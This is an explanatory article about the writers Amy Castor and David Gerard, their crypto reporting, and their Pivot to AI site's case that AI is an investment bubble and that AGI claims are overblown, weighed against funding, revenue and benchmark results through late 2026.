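# Amy Castor and Pivot to AI's skeptical coverage of the AI industry

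## Amy Castor, David Gerard and how Pivot to AI began

Pivot to AI is a news site that takes a hostile view of the artificial intelligence industry. It also has a newsletter, a podcast and a video series. Amy Castor and David Gerard, two writers known for criticizing cryptocurrency, launched it in June 2024. In *Crypto is going*, an issue of their crypto newsletter, they pitched the site as "Web 3 Is Going Great, but it's AI", after the critic Molly White's running log of crypto disasters. They mainly argue that AI is a bubble, meaning that investment far exceeds what the products can earn and prices must fall sharply. They also mock "AI doom", their term for the view that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity, and collect cases of AI products that failed or did harm.

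Three terms come up throughout their work. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it is the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary, even among AI companies. Venture capital is money invested in young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously.

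### Castor's crypto reporting

Castor did not start out as a sceptic. Bitcoin Magazine's author page *Amy Castor* credits her with 103 posts and describes her as a freelance writer who "enthusiastically follows Bitcoin and Ethereum". According to CoinGeek, a crypto news site that interviewed her in 2021, she had been a marketing writer and taught herself the subject partly by attending lectures at MIT, including some by Gary Gensler, who later became the chief US securities regulator. She wrote for several crypto publications, then gave them up for her own blog, where she found that her stories drew the most attention. *About Me* also lists Foreign Policy, Al Jazeera and MIT Technology Review among the outlets that have published her.

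Much of Castor's early reputation comes from her reporting on QuadrigaCX, once Canada's largest crypto exchange, where customers deposited money to buy and sell digital coins. It failed in January 2019, after its founder, Gerald Cotten, died in India at the age of 30, apparently taking with him the keys to the offline wallets that held customers' coins. Castor counted 115,000 customers in *How the hell did we get here?*, and the exchange owed them 250 million Canadian dollars. Her timeline treated the death as a late stage of a much older story, and she investigated how it began. CoinGeek's *More details about QuadrigaCX co founders past emerge* said that she had "consistently been on top of this story" and reported her finding that, years before Quadriga, Cotten and his co-founder Michael Patryn had worked together on Midas Gold, a site that exchanged money for an early digital currency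 called Liberty Reserve.

In a February 2020 post that was fairly typical of her work, Castor examined whether Quadriga had moved money through Crypto Capital, a payment processor that was itself missing some $850 million. She published two documents from people who said they were Quadriga creditors. One showed a wire of 50,000 Canadian dollars to a German company linked to the processor. She noted that the other was undated. She also included a 2018 email in which Cotten told Bloomberg that the exchange had used Crypto Capital. She said that nobody yet knew whether the processor still held any Quadriga funds, and she later listed her corrections at the foot of the page. The post is careful and much drier in tone than the AI coverage that came later.

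Castor wrote in *‘Bitcoin Widow,’ by Jennifer Robertson (QuadrigaCX)* that Cotten had run the exchange "like a Ponzi", a scheme that pays earlier customers with later customers' deposits. Staff of the Ontario Securities Commission also concluded that the collapse resulted from a fraud by Cotten, though they noted that no tribunal or court had tested their findings.

### The bitcoin prediction

Quadriga was one man's fraud, but in the 2021 interview Castor made a much broader claim about bitcoin itself. That claim is the closest thing to a track record for the forecasts she and Gerard later made about AI.

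Bitcoin then stood at about $60,000, up from about $10,000 the previous September. Castor told CoinGeek that it had no intrinsic value, which usually means that an asset pays its owner nothing and is worth whatever the next buyer will give for it. People were running in, she said, "in the hopes that it'll go up higher", which works only while more people keep arriving. She compared it to musical chairs, with few places to sit when the music stopped, and expected a repeat of the crash that followed the 2017 boom: "This is a bubble, the bubble is going to pop." According to CoinGeek's podcast page for the interview, she predicted that bitcoin would still be around but without much value "as we see it today".

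In January 2022, Castor admitted in *New QuadrigaCX documentary*, and the older posts filed with it, that she had expected the crash "months ago" and still expected it. It had come by June, when bitcoin was below $20,000, down two thirds from its price at the time of the interview. In the headline of her post about the drop, she added that bitcoin had "further to go".

In March 2024, Castor's blog reported a new all-time high for bitcoin. Anyone who had bought at $60,000 on the day of the interview and held through the crash was in profit about three years later. Castor joked about the record ("Wow, that thing's still around?"), and the title of another post that month began "Bitcoin goes up, so it must come down".

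Castor was right about the crash but wrong about what followed, at least up to March 2024. A record price does not refute the argument about intrinsic value, since speculators can bid up an asset twice. But it does mean the argument was a poor guide to bitcoin's price in any given year. A prediction that bitcoin will crash eventually is also hard to disprove without a date.

### Gerard and "Crypto collapse"

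Gerard, born in Perth, Australia, in 1967, came to crypto from IT. The biography on his site describes him as a retired Unix system administrator who had to follow new technologies for his employers and warn them off "the bad ones". He is also a music journalist, with a music blog that dates from 2001. His news site is named after his first crypto book, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017). *Libra Shrugged* (2020), his second, is about Facebook's attempt to launch a currency.

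Gerard reported that he and Castor travelled to Vancouver in February 2020 to give interviews for a Canadian television documentary about the Quadriga exchange. By mid-2022 they were writing together regularly, and their joint work included a history of NFTs, the tokens that record ownership of a digital item such as a picture.

Then the crypto market collapsed, and they covered it in a running series. The post titles on Gerard's blog show the series taking shape within weeks. A post on 13 June 2022 covered Celsius, a company that took customers' coins and promised them interest. A "latecomer's guide" to the crash followed the next day, and "Crypto collapse latest" on 22 June. By July the title had settled into "Crypto collapse" followed by a list of that week's casualties, including the lender Voyager and the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital.

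Castor's blog followed the Celsius bankruptcy almost hearing by hearing, with reports on 1 November and on 5, 7 and 8 December 2022. Between the November and December reports, the exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was arrested before Christmas. The newsletter covered both cases for well over a year. Castor and Gerard's suspicion of FTX proved justified. Every senior FTX executive except Bankman-Fried pleaded guilty, as they noted in 2024 when they reported that one of those executives, Ryan Salame, had been sentenced to seven and a half years.

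Pivot to AI later inherited the format of Castor and Gerard's *Crypto collapse* series. A typical issue opened with a borrowed joke, followed by short items under facetious headings, each with a linked source name in square brackets at the end. Under the heading "Crypto's not dead! Look, it's still twitching", Castor and Gerard (2023) reported that venture investment in crypto had gone from $21.6 billion in 2022 to $0.5 billion "so far in 2023", citing an article in Fortune. The drop was real and enormous, although the figures compare a full year with part of one. In the spring of 2024, around the time of bitcoin's new record, the series changed its name, and issues now had titles such as "Crypto is going great" and "Crypto is going sideways".

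### A joke that ran to three thousand words

Castor and Gerard began covering AI as filler during a quiet spell in crypto at the start of June 2023. Some crypto companies and investors were rebranding themselves as AI businesses, and one of the pair suggested doing the same as a joke. "Crypto collapse? Get in loser, we're pivoting to AI", published on 3 June, was supposed to be a quick piece but ran to three thousand words.

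Castor and Gerard (2023) argued that AI was "the same grift" as crypto and often the work of the same people, and called ChatGPT "a stupendously scaled-up autocomplete". They ended by promising to return to crypto next time. A few days later Gerard commented on Freethought Blogs' *The AI hype machine might be in trouble* (2023) to make sure Castor got her share of the credit. He gave two reasons for the essay: half the crypto blogs were attempting "unconvincing pivots to AI", and it let him "get stuck into the LessWrong rationalists", the online community where much early argument about AI risk took place. By then, he added, the two were back on crypto. There was plenty to cover, because US regulators sued the exchanges Binance and Coinbase that month, and Castor's blog published three posts on Binance alone.

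Castor and Gerard had left open the possibility of writing more about AI if there was something worth saying and, in particular, if their paying readers liked the first piece. They published a sequel on 12 September 2023, again because crypto was "being dull", and described venture capital in it as "professional gambling", in which "one big winner can pay for a lot of failures". Two more pieces followed in November, one about OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman (dated 18 November on Gerard's blog), and one about Microsoft's part in the aftermath (dated 21 November). Both were quick reactions to the news, closer to what the site would become than the long essays had been. Another item, about a fake AI company called Vortax, appeared in April 2024, and the site opened in June.

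### Format and funding

The site replaced essays with news posts that each take up one story, mock it and list its sources. Later the posts also became scripts for videos and a podcast. Gerard's biography mentions a daily YouTube channel, and the listing for his podcast, *Pivot to AI*, which had reached 333 episodes by April 2026, advertises "the latest foolishness from the AI bubble, every weekday". Its slogan, "It can't be that stupid, you must be prompting it wrong", mocks people who blame the user when a chatbot fails. Episodes are short, and three from autumn 2025 in MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Pivot to AI* run from about three and a half minutes to just under eight.

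Each entry in the podcast listing links to a text version, the sources and usually earlier posts on the same subject, so listeners can check the work. The sources vary a lot. An April 2026 episode about the Associated Press cites a journalists' union, the agency's own report on its staff buyouts and a Semafor article. A March 2026 episode about companies facing large bills for AI cites one Wall Street Journal article, four social media posts and a personal blog. Posts and blogs can provide a good anecdote, but they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

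Readers fund this work. In 2023 Castor and Gerard each had a Patreon account, where supporters pay monthly, and their first AI essay opened with an appeal for money and an offer of stickers. Gerard's tiers ranged from $5 a month to $100 for companies, "for your analyst newsletter budget". By 2026 the listing also included requests for one-off donations, shirts and mugs for sale, and Amazon links to items such as a power bank. The arrangement keeps the site free of AI companies' money, but it also means that the income comes from people who enjoy seeing the industry mocked. Castor and Gerard had said at the outset that those people's reaction would help decide whether they wrote about AI again.

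### Who wrote what

Castor and Gerard share the byline on the two long essays of 2023. The authorship of the November pieces is slightly less clear, but Castor's blog lists both and announced the first as "we've got a new Pivot to AI post". The index of Gerard's blog doesn't settle the question, since it puts "by David Gerard" beside everything, including the June essay, which opens with a joint byline. Castor and Gerard also announced the site jointly in June 2024.

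After that summer Castor's name gradually disappears from the record. The post list on her site stops in August 2024, and the last entry Gerard filed under her name is a recording of a question session with patrons from 8 September 2024. In October 2024 the Australian podcaster Stilgherrian (2024) introduced Gerard as "co-editor" of Pivot to AI in *The 9pm AI Just Doesn't Work with David Gerard (#NotAllAI)*, which implies that there was still another editor. In February 2026 Stilgherrian wrote only that Gerard "produces the newsletter" in *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard*, and two months later the podcast listing named Gerard as sole author. The listing still asks supporters to "buy us useful things", but the word "us" is weak evidence of a second writer.

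Some accounts now leave Castor out of the founding too. 1/200's *The AI Scam and the Coming Crash*, a notice for an interview with Gerard, says that he started the blog and the YouTube channel and doesn't mention her. Castor's own account differs, and it should carry more weight on the founding. In August 2026, her home page said that she was retired, that the two had launched the site together and that Gerard was carrying on with it: "He does a great job. Send him money!" She doesn't say when she retired or how much she wrote in the site's first months. The 2023 essays are therefore good evidence of what both of them thought, but a 2026 episode is evidence only of what Gerard thinks, even though Castor praises his work.

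## Their argument that the AI boom repeats the crypto boom

When Castor and Gerard called AI "the same grift" as crypto in June 2023, they were making claims about who was investing, what the word "AI" means, how the companies treat the law and why the public believes them. Their claims about people have held up better than their claims about the technology.

### The comparison in the 2023 essay

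Castor and Gerard named two venture capital firms that had backed crypto and then moved into AI. Sequoia Capital, which had published and later deleted a glowing profile of the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, had "gone full AI". Paradigm, which had specialized in crypto, had broadened its focus to include AI. Sequoia is the weaker example, since it had backed technology companies for decades before bitcoin existed and was likely to invest in whatever came next.

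Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms, invests heavily in both AI and crypto and never left crypto. A reader who asked about this under the essay was told that the firm had raised billions on the crypto story and could no longer back out. According to figures the firm published in October 2025, about 1,000 people had left crypto for AI start-ups since November 2022, while crypto companies had hired about as many from finance, technology and other industries (Garcia, 2025, *Crypto lost 1,000 jobs to AI since ChatGPT launched*). The firm has an obvious interest in making crypto look healthy, and its figures cover workers rather than investors. Still, a thousand people in three years can't have supplied much of the AI workforce.

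Sam Altman of OpenAI is a better link between AI and crypto. He also co-founded Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's irises to check that each account belongs to a different person. Castor and Gerard called it a "proof-of-eyeball cryptocurrency" and noted that it had already created a black market in biometric data. The investors overlap too. Garcia lists Worldcoin among the companies that Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm has backed. Altman's crypto venture is a fair reason to be wary of his promises, but it is much weaker evidence about ChatGPT, which people can use without buying a coin.

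Castor and Gerard also compared "AI" to "Web3", the crypto industry's name for a future internet built on blockchains, the shared ledgers that record who owns which coins. They argued that both are marketing labels for technologies that have nothing else in common. Their list for "AI" ran from ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot, to expert systems and large language models (LLMs). They were partly right, since companies do put the label on almost anything and ELIZA works nothing like ChatGPT. But they also listed transformers separately from LLMs, although most LLMs are transformers, a kind of neural network. And they themselves traced the boom to machine learning, in which a program works out rules from data, so the label did refer to a real technology.

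Castor and Gerard took their account of the business plan from the technologist Anil Dash, who observed that venture capitalists break the law as hard as they can, then get new laws written around what they have done. They pointed out that AI companies had trained their products on people's work without permission, and that GitHub faced a lawsuit over Copilot, its coding assistant. Altman had asked US senators to license large AI providers while threatening to pull OpenAI out of Europe over rules he disliked. This is decent evidence of lobbying, though the lawsuit is only an allegation. But Dash traced the plan back to Uber and Airbnb, which both lasted, so AI companies' use of it doesn't show whether AI will turn out like Uber or like Web3.

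Castor and Gerard thought the big risk in both industries was "human gullibility in the face of lying grifters", with help from the press. One of their examples was a pair of lawyers who trusted ChatGPT to write their briefs and got invented precedents. A reader objected that people have always believed made-up stories and that AI at best makes producing them slightly faster. The analogy is also loose because someone who bought a worthless token was wrong about its resale price, while the lawyers got into trouble because ChatGPT works well enough to produce text that looks like a legal brief but still invents precedents.

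### Whether usefulness breaks the comparison

The most important objection in the essay's comment section came from the same reader, who wrote that AI was overhyped but "It actually works and does useful things", including in the reader's own job, which involved image recognition software. Anything that used a blockchain, the reader added, could "immediately be made more efficient by removing the blockchain". The reply acknowledged that there was "interesting stuff that works" and expressed a wish that it were called something other than AI. The essay had already conceded that the technology "is interesting and does things".

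The reader who raised this objection in 2023 wasn't defending chatbots, having repeatedly opened ChatGPT and closed it again, unable to think of a use for it. Two years later Christina Wodtke, a veteran web designer, extended the objection to LLMs in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog (Willison, 2025). She wrote that the people who built the early web "gave blockchain the sniff test and walked away" but were now coding with AI "like it's 1995". She didn't deny the resemblance in behaviour, and complained of bad actors, inflated claims and venture capitalists throwing money at anything with AI in the pitch, but she considered that normal for a big technological change.

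Wodtke based her objection on an impression rather than a count, and excited programmers have been wrong before. But she chose her examples well, because these programmers had the skills and opportunity to join the crypto boom and mostly stayed out. Her objection seriously weakens the claim in one of the essay's headings, "AI is the new NFT", because people bought NFTs mainly to resell them, whereas they pay for a coding assistant because they want the code.

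### From the S&P 500 warning to "Depression 2"

Gerard developed the financial side of the argument and wrote its first full version alone in April 2024, because "Amy is still busy". He reasoned that LLMs make up facts, that the problem was getting worse, and that companies therefore couldn't sell them to replace workers wherever details matter. The companies would have no route to profit, and investors would lose patience. AI stocks were "holding up the S&P 500", the index of about 500 large US companies, so when AI funding collapsed, technology shares would crash and crypto would follow.

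His example was Stability AI, a start-up that had raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion and had $4 million in cash left by October 2023. This shows how fast an AI company can spend money, but it is weak evidence about the industry, since venture capitalists expect most of the companies they fund to fail.

Gerard thought there was enough venture money for "another couple of years". He also cited the writer Ed Zitron, one of the best-known critics of AI companies' finances, who expected the bubble to last only three more quarters, until the end of 2024. Gerard added that the gossip matched Zitron's estimate.

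A commenter called titotal, who had read a draft, asked why the AI boom should end so soon. Titotal pointed out that bitcoin hype had lasted about a decade without a single widespread use, whereas people used LLMs. Gerard answered that crypto had ended any belief he had in rational markets, but that AI lacked bitcoin's Ponzi-like structure. He wrote in the published piece that AI gave the ordinary speculator no path to "getting rich for free". Subscribing to ChatGPT makes nobody rich, but anyone could buy a coin and hope to sell it for more, and people with that hope revived crypto after every crash.

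It's a good answer, but it gives up part of the original comparison. If AI companies can't depend on a steady supply of small speculators, they have to depend on customers and large investors, so their sales matter in a way that sales never did for bitcoin. Gerard also misjudged how long the large investors would last. Zitron's deadline passed at the end of 2024 and Gerard's in the spring of 2026, both without a crash. The forecast moved, as Castor's bitcoin prediction had. In an August 2025 headline, the site predicted that the bubble would continue "until 2027".

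By then the idea had spread well beyond its early critics. On 28 September 2025 Gerard released an episode titled "The finance press finally says the words 'AI bubble'", with the tagline "Great Depression 2: Depress Harder". The sources listed for it in MyPodcastData include the consultancy Bain, which estimated that funding AI's growth would take $2 trillion in new revenue, and a Fortune story in which Deutsche Bank called the boom unsustainable unless spending kept soaring. Gerard deserves credit for having said something similar for well over a year, whatever one thinks of his dates.

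Later titles focus increasingly on debt. Gerard had already covered loans secured on graphics chips in July 2025, under the tagline "That famously long-term asset class". "Blue Owl won't give your money back. This is fine." followed in February 2026. Blue Owl is an investment firm that had set up a joint venture with Meta to build a huge data center. Gerard's listed sources include Bloomberg reports that the firm had halted redemptions, so some investors couldn't withdraw their money. The sources tie Blue Owl to AI, but their headlines don't show that data centers caused the halt.

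In early 2026, Gerard was also talking about "Depression 2" and comparing the boom to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after accounting fraud. A reader asked him in an online discussion what could set off the crash, given that AI companies seemed able to create "fake money from nothing" indefinitely. Gerard blamed a lot of bad accounting on Wall Street, of which AI was only one part, and weakened institutions, including a prospective head of the US central bank whose economics he considered disastrous. Another commenter replied more usefully that power companies and staff want real money, and that banks lend against shares in AI companies. If those shares fall, the banks demand repayment, the borrowers sell shares to raise the money, and prices fall further.

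The 2024 warning about the stock market has been partly tested. In February 2026 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, announced record results, but its shares fell 5.46% in a day. Yardeni Research, a market analysis firm, said nervousness about AI stocks was dragging down the entire US market while British, Japanese and South Korean shares rose strongly (Fortune, 2026). Gerard was right that the index depended heavily on AI, but a few sluggish weeks are much milder than the crash he predicted.

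### OpenAI's $110 billion

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced what it described as $110 billion in new investment. Four days later an episode of Pivot to AI called it "$25b and some promises". Readers can check most of that against the companies' own documents.

According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), Amazon was to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank were to invest $30 billion each. Under the terms in Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, Amazon had to buy $15 billion of shares on 31 March, subject to closing conditions. It would owe the other $35 billion only when OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares in the United States, though it could choose to pay earlier. That obligation would lapse at the end of 2028.

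SoftBank's money had no such trigger, but it was spread over the year. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) schedules three payments of $10 billion, for 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. Gerard presumably got his figure of $25 billion by adding Amazon's $15 billion to SoftBank's first $10 billion. That figure was correct for the cash those two investors were due to hand over within about a month.

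The phrase "some promises" was less fair, because it treated SoftBank's dated instalments like Amazon's conditional $35 billion. *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), 每经网's Chinese report on SoftBank's November results, confirms that SoftBank paid all three instalments on time, bringing its total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion for a stake of about 13%. If Amazon also paid its $15 billion on the due date, OpenAI had received at least $45 billion of the $110 billion by October. Nvidia's $30 billion would bring that to $75 billion, but it is less clear whether Nvidia had paid.

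Gerard had raised similar doubts a year earlier, in a headline about SoftBank's "$40 billion deal" with OpenAI that added "Or maybe $30 billion, probably". Under SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), most of that money depended on OpenAI reorganizing its finances. OpenAI did so, and the deal went through despite Gerard's doubts, with SoftBank making the last payment on 26 December 2025. His lower number did match SoftBank's own contribution, which was $30 billion alongside money from other investors, according to the figures in its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

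The tagline of the March 2026 episode was "It's not circular! More of a Moebius strip". In a circular deal, a supplier invests in its own customer, as Amazon did with OpenAI. In the accompanying partnership, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of computing capacity running on Amazon's Trainium chips, so some of Amazon's money will come back to it as payment. ITPro's *OpenAI has a bold plan to pay for its $1 trillion spending* describes two earlier examples, a plan for Nvidia to invest $100 billion in OpenAI so that OpenAI could buy Nvidia's chips and an offer from AMD, a rival chipmaker, to sell OpenAI 160 million of its own shares at a penny each. Gerard reported in February 2026 that the $100 billion plan was off.

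The supplier in such a deal delivers real chips and receives real shares, but the deal is risky because it makes demand look stronger than it is. If the customer fails, the supplier also loses both its investment and its future sales to that customer.

SoftBank's money carries a different risk because much of it was borrowed. SoftBank took out a $40 billion bridge loan, which is short-term credit used until longer-term financing is arranged, and The Next Web (2026) reported that its bets on OpenAI were making credit rating agencies nervous. It borrowed the full $10 billion for the April payment, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026), and did the same in July. It funded the October payment with a bond sale. IT之家's *软银完成对OpenAI最后一笔投资，300亿美元承诺全部到位* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, cites Reuters as calling the sale the largest corporate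 high-yield bond issue ever. High-yield bonds pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. SoftBank has since repaid what it drew on the bridge loan for OpenAI, so lenders were still willing to fund the boom in the autumn of 2026, though at higher interest rates.

### The forecasts against late 2026

In October 2025 Gerard ran an episode titled "ChatGPT sales flat, Altman offers OpenAI adult chat", but sales did not stay flat. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies were at $100 billion by July. Annualized revenue is recent sales scaled up to a year, so for a growing company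 it is higher than actual revenue over the past year, but under any plausible adjustment customers are still paying for the product. This is the worst result for the 2024 argument, which depended on AI having no route to paying customers.

Nvidia's results are weaker evidence against the skeptics than they first appear, because its revenue is other companies' spending. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, with a net income of $65.3 billion. About 93% of that revenue, or roughly $108 billion, came from data centers. Those customers paid Nvidia more in three months than OpenAI and Anthropic together would take in over a year at July's rate. Many of them, such as Meta, make money from AI in other ways, and the two labs were growing fast. Even so, companies have to earn much more from AI to justify buying chips at that rate.

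Losses are harder to measure, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published little about their costs. Bateman and Zitron (2025), in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, discussed documents Zitron had seen, according to which OpenAI spent $12.4 billion running its models from the start of 2024 to September 2025. Zitron estimated that this was two or three times its revenue, not counting the cost of training new models. His figures predate most of the growth Todd counted, and progress in 2026 has refuted his claim that models weren't getting better. But revenue can multiply without producing a profit. In spring 2026, Fast Company Middle East reported that analysts at HSBC and Deutsche Bank thought companies like OpenAI might need hundreds of billions of dollars more for computing before they made a profit.

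OpenAI's fundraising suggests the same. In March 2026, the technology writer Om Malik discussed its offer of guaranteed 17.5% returns to private equity firms in om.co's *More Magic Math from OpenAI?*. Malik thought it was the kind of deal a company makes when "the future is taking longer than expected". By October, OpenAI was looking for at least another $30 billion, according to IT之家. Its spending pledges had reached about $1 trillion by October 2025.

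Borrowing has spread the risk well beyond venture capital. In July, DSHR's Blog (2026), which lists signs that the bubble is about to deflate, quoted the economist Torsten Slok as saying that AI accounted for 87% of venture funding and nearly half of new investment-grade bonds, the kind that cautious investors hold. Gerard's coverage has held up best on this subject. The chain reaction in the "Depression 2" thread, in which falling shares force borrowers to sell, is at least possible when companies borrow against AI shares. SoftBank has tried to borrow against its stake in OpenAI, though according to a May headline in 每经网, it was cutting the target for the loan from $10 billion to $6 billion.

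Gerard's prediction for 2027 is still open. Zitron makes a similar one in Where's Your Ed At's *AI Bubble 2027*, arguing that OpenAI or Anthropic has to collapse for the bubble to burst and that going public will be "nigh-on impossible" for either. His claim about going public may soon prove wrong. OpenAI has confidentially filed for a listing, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is on a Hot Streak. But How Long Will It Last?*, and a completed listing would also require Amazon to pay any of its $35 billion still outstanding. According to a November 2026 headline in 每经网, Anthropic would start pitching its shares to investors within days.

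Whether AI products are useless is a separate question from whether investors have spent too much on them. Bateman, who finds ChatGPT valuable, asked Zitron whether believing in a bubble requires believing that "the tech sucks". Zitron replied that LLMs were not a bad idea on their face, but that the finances left no hope for them. The dot-com crash is the usual precedent. Wolf Street's *Is it Really Different this Time?* notes that the Nasdaq, the US stock index that included most internet companies, fell 78% in two and a half years, and "the internet thrived" anyway. Investors who had been right about the technology still lost nearly everything because they had paid too much.

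So AI's usefulness counts heavily against the likeness to NFTs but doesn't refute the bubble argument, and a bubble wouldn't show that the products are worthless. Gerard's 2024 piece didn't separate the claim that AI products are worthless from the claim that AI investment is a bubble, and the first claim turned out to be wrong. The second now depends on whether revenue can catch up in time, and chip buyers have less time than railway builders did. Advanced AI chips stay useful at the leading edge for about three years, according to LIMS's *AI's double bubble trouble*, so a company that bought them in late 2026 has until about the end of 2029 to earn its money back.

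## Their case against AGI claims and warnings of AI catastrophe

In June 2023, Castor and Gerard claimed that ChatGPT was just scaled-up autocomplete. "Really, that's all that it is," they wrote. If they were right, AGI was a fantasy and nobody needed to fear a machine takeover. "Mashing the autocomplete button isn't going to destroy humanity," they wrote. Gerard's 2024 forecast that AI companies would find no route to profit depended on the same claim about ChatGPT.

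### The autocomplete claim

Castor and Gerard described the first stage of an LLM's training fairly accurately. The program takes in text and gives every possible next word (strictly, every word fragment) a probability. The training software compares those probabilities with the word the writer actually used, then adjusts the program's internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable. After training on a vast amount of text, the program can write by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

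No step in that process checks whether the text is true. Castor and Gerard pointed out that people say ChatGPT is "hallucinating" when it gets something wrong, although it produces its correct answers in the same way. Readers can't tell from an answer's fluency whether it is correct.

Their mistake was to infer what a program can do from how it is trained. Training a program to predict the next word doesn't limit the methods it can learn for doing so. Suppose a program has to predict what follows "3,417 × 286 =" and millions of other sums it has never seen. It can't have memorized the answers, so the best way to predict them is to multiply. A similar argument applies, less neatly, to predicting the next line of a proof or a piece of software. Only tests could show whether a given model has learned to do these things.

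The description was also incomplete even in 2023, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further on people's ratings of its answers. Developers later trained models on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check, and this training does reward correct answers.

Castor and Gerard were just as dismissive of Altman's theory that bigger systems with more data would reach AGI. They saw "no actual reason" to think more data would make autocomplete think like a person, though they allowed it might produce better approximations of text. One reader objected that Altman had told Wired the age of giant models was over. The reply was that Altman had "a vague connection to reality" but said a lot of things.

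Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science and a prominent critic of LLMs, was more careful. He said in 2024 that generative AI might improve, but probably because developers had added "other things beyond more data and compute". His view has held up better, since training on problems with checkable answers was one such addition.

### Results since 2023

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was alarmed by how quickly it gave ordinary people delusions. Castor and Gerard also argued that better chatbots only make this "ELIZA effect" stronger. A user's feeling that ChatGPT understands is therefore poor evidence that it does, though the effect can't raise a program's score on a test with objective answers.

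One such test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%, which looked like strong evidence for Castor and Gerard at the time. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The standard scores better show what the models can do without special help.

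In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, listed the creator of the ARC tests, François Chollet, among scientists who mostly doubted that larger LLMs alone would reach AGI.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, as Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It still fell short on most projects, so anyone who uses it without checking the work is taking a risk. But Castor and Gerard described the AI of 2023 as being at "the extremely unreliable chatbot level", and such a chatbot couldn't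 have completed two in five freelance projects to a professional standard.

Mathematics is the hardest case for their argument. In December 2026 an Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The problem concerns a Hilbert space, a version of ordinary space that can have infinitely many dimensions, and operators, which are rules for moving its points around. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The model constructed one that doesn't, and a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers, which reject any step that doesn't follow, however plausible it sounds.

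This evidence shows that next-word training didn't impose the limit Castor and Gerard thought it did, though it doesn't show that AGI has arrived, and on some definitions AGI clearly hasn't.

### "Fake and sucks"

Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer, criticized this kind of skepticism in its December 2024 article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He divided the critics into people who think that AI "is fake and sucks" and people like himself who think it is "real and dangerous". According to Newton, the first group believes that LLMs predict without understanding, that making them bigger brings diminishing gains, and that these limits are permanent, so investors will probably never get their money back. That is close to Castor and Gerard's case, although Newton associated it with Marcus and didn't mention them.

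Newton's evidence that AI was real included ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year, and a list of uses. In one, a bank had halved its customers' losses to scams. In another, software had reproduced the lost voice of a patient with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. The spending is the weakest evidence, because Castor and Gerard's complaint is that investors have poor judgment, and Newton admitted that investors had been wrong about crypto.

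Newton was more persuasive about the skeptics' record. Marcus had made fun of GPT-2's arithmetic and GPT-3's absurd solutions to everyday problems, and GPT-4 then answered his prompts correctly. Newton thought such critics were "staring at the floor of AI's current abilities" while developers raised the ceiling. Marcus replied that new models are often trained on the exact published examples and then fail on slight variations. That was a reasonable worry in 2024, but it can't explain how a model solved an open mathematical problem, since there was no published solution to copy.

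Several skeptics thought Newton had invented his opponents. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* (2024) accused him of echoing industry talking points and attacking straw men. Dave Karpf argued in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* (2024) that AI is real but the hype is manufactured. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* (2024), Marcus complained that Newton's almost exclusive focus on him was misleading, and argued that society needs skeptics more as AI gains power.

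Riley agreed that Newton had misread the movement, but he defended Castor and Gerard less than he did most other skeptics. He sorted skeptics into groups and asked whether each group believed that AI was fake or that it sucked. He answered no for nearly all of them, but "Kind of" for the group that contained Castor, Gerard and Ed Zitron, and remarked that "This is not the wing for nuance." When he pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and Pivot to AI.

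So Newton's label was unfair to most skeptics, but it roughly fit these two. The fit wasn't exact because they had conceded from the start that the technology can do some things.

### Who gains from the warnings

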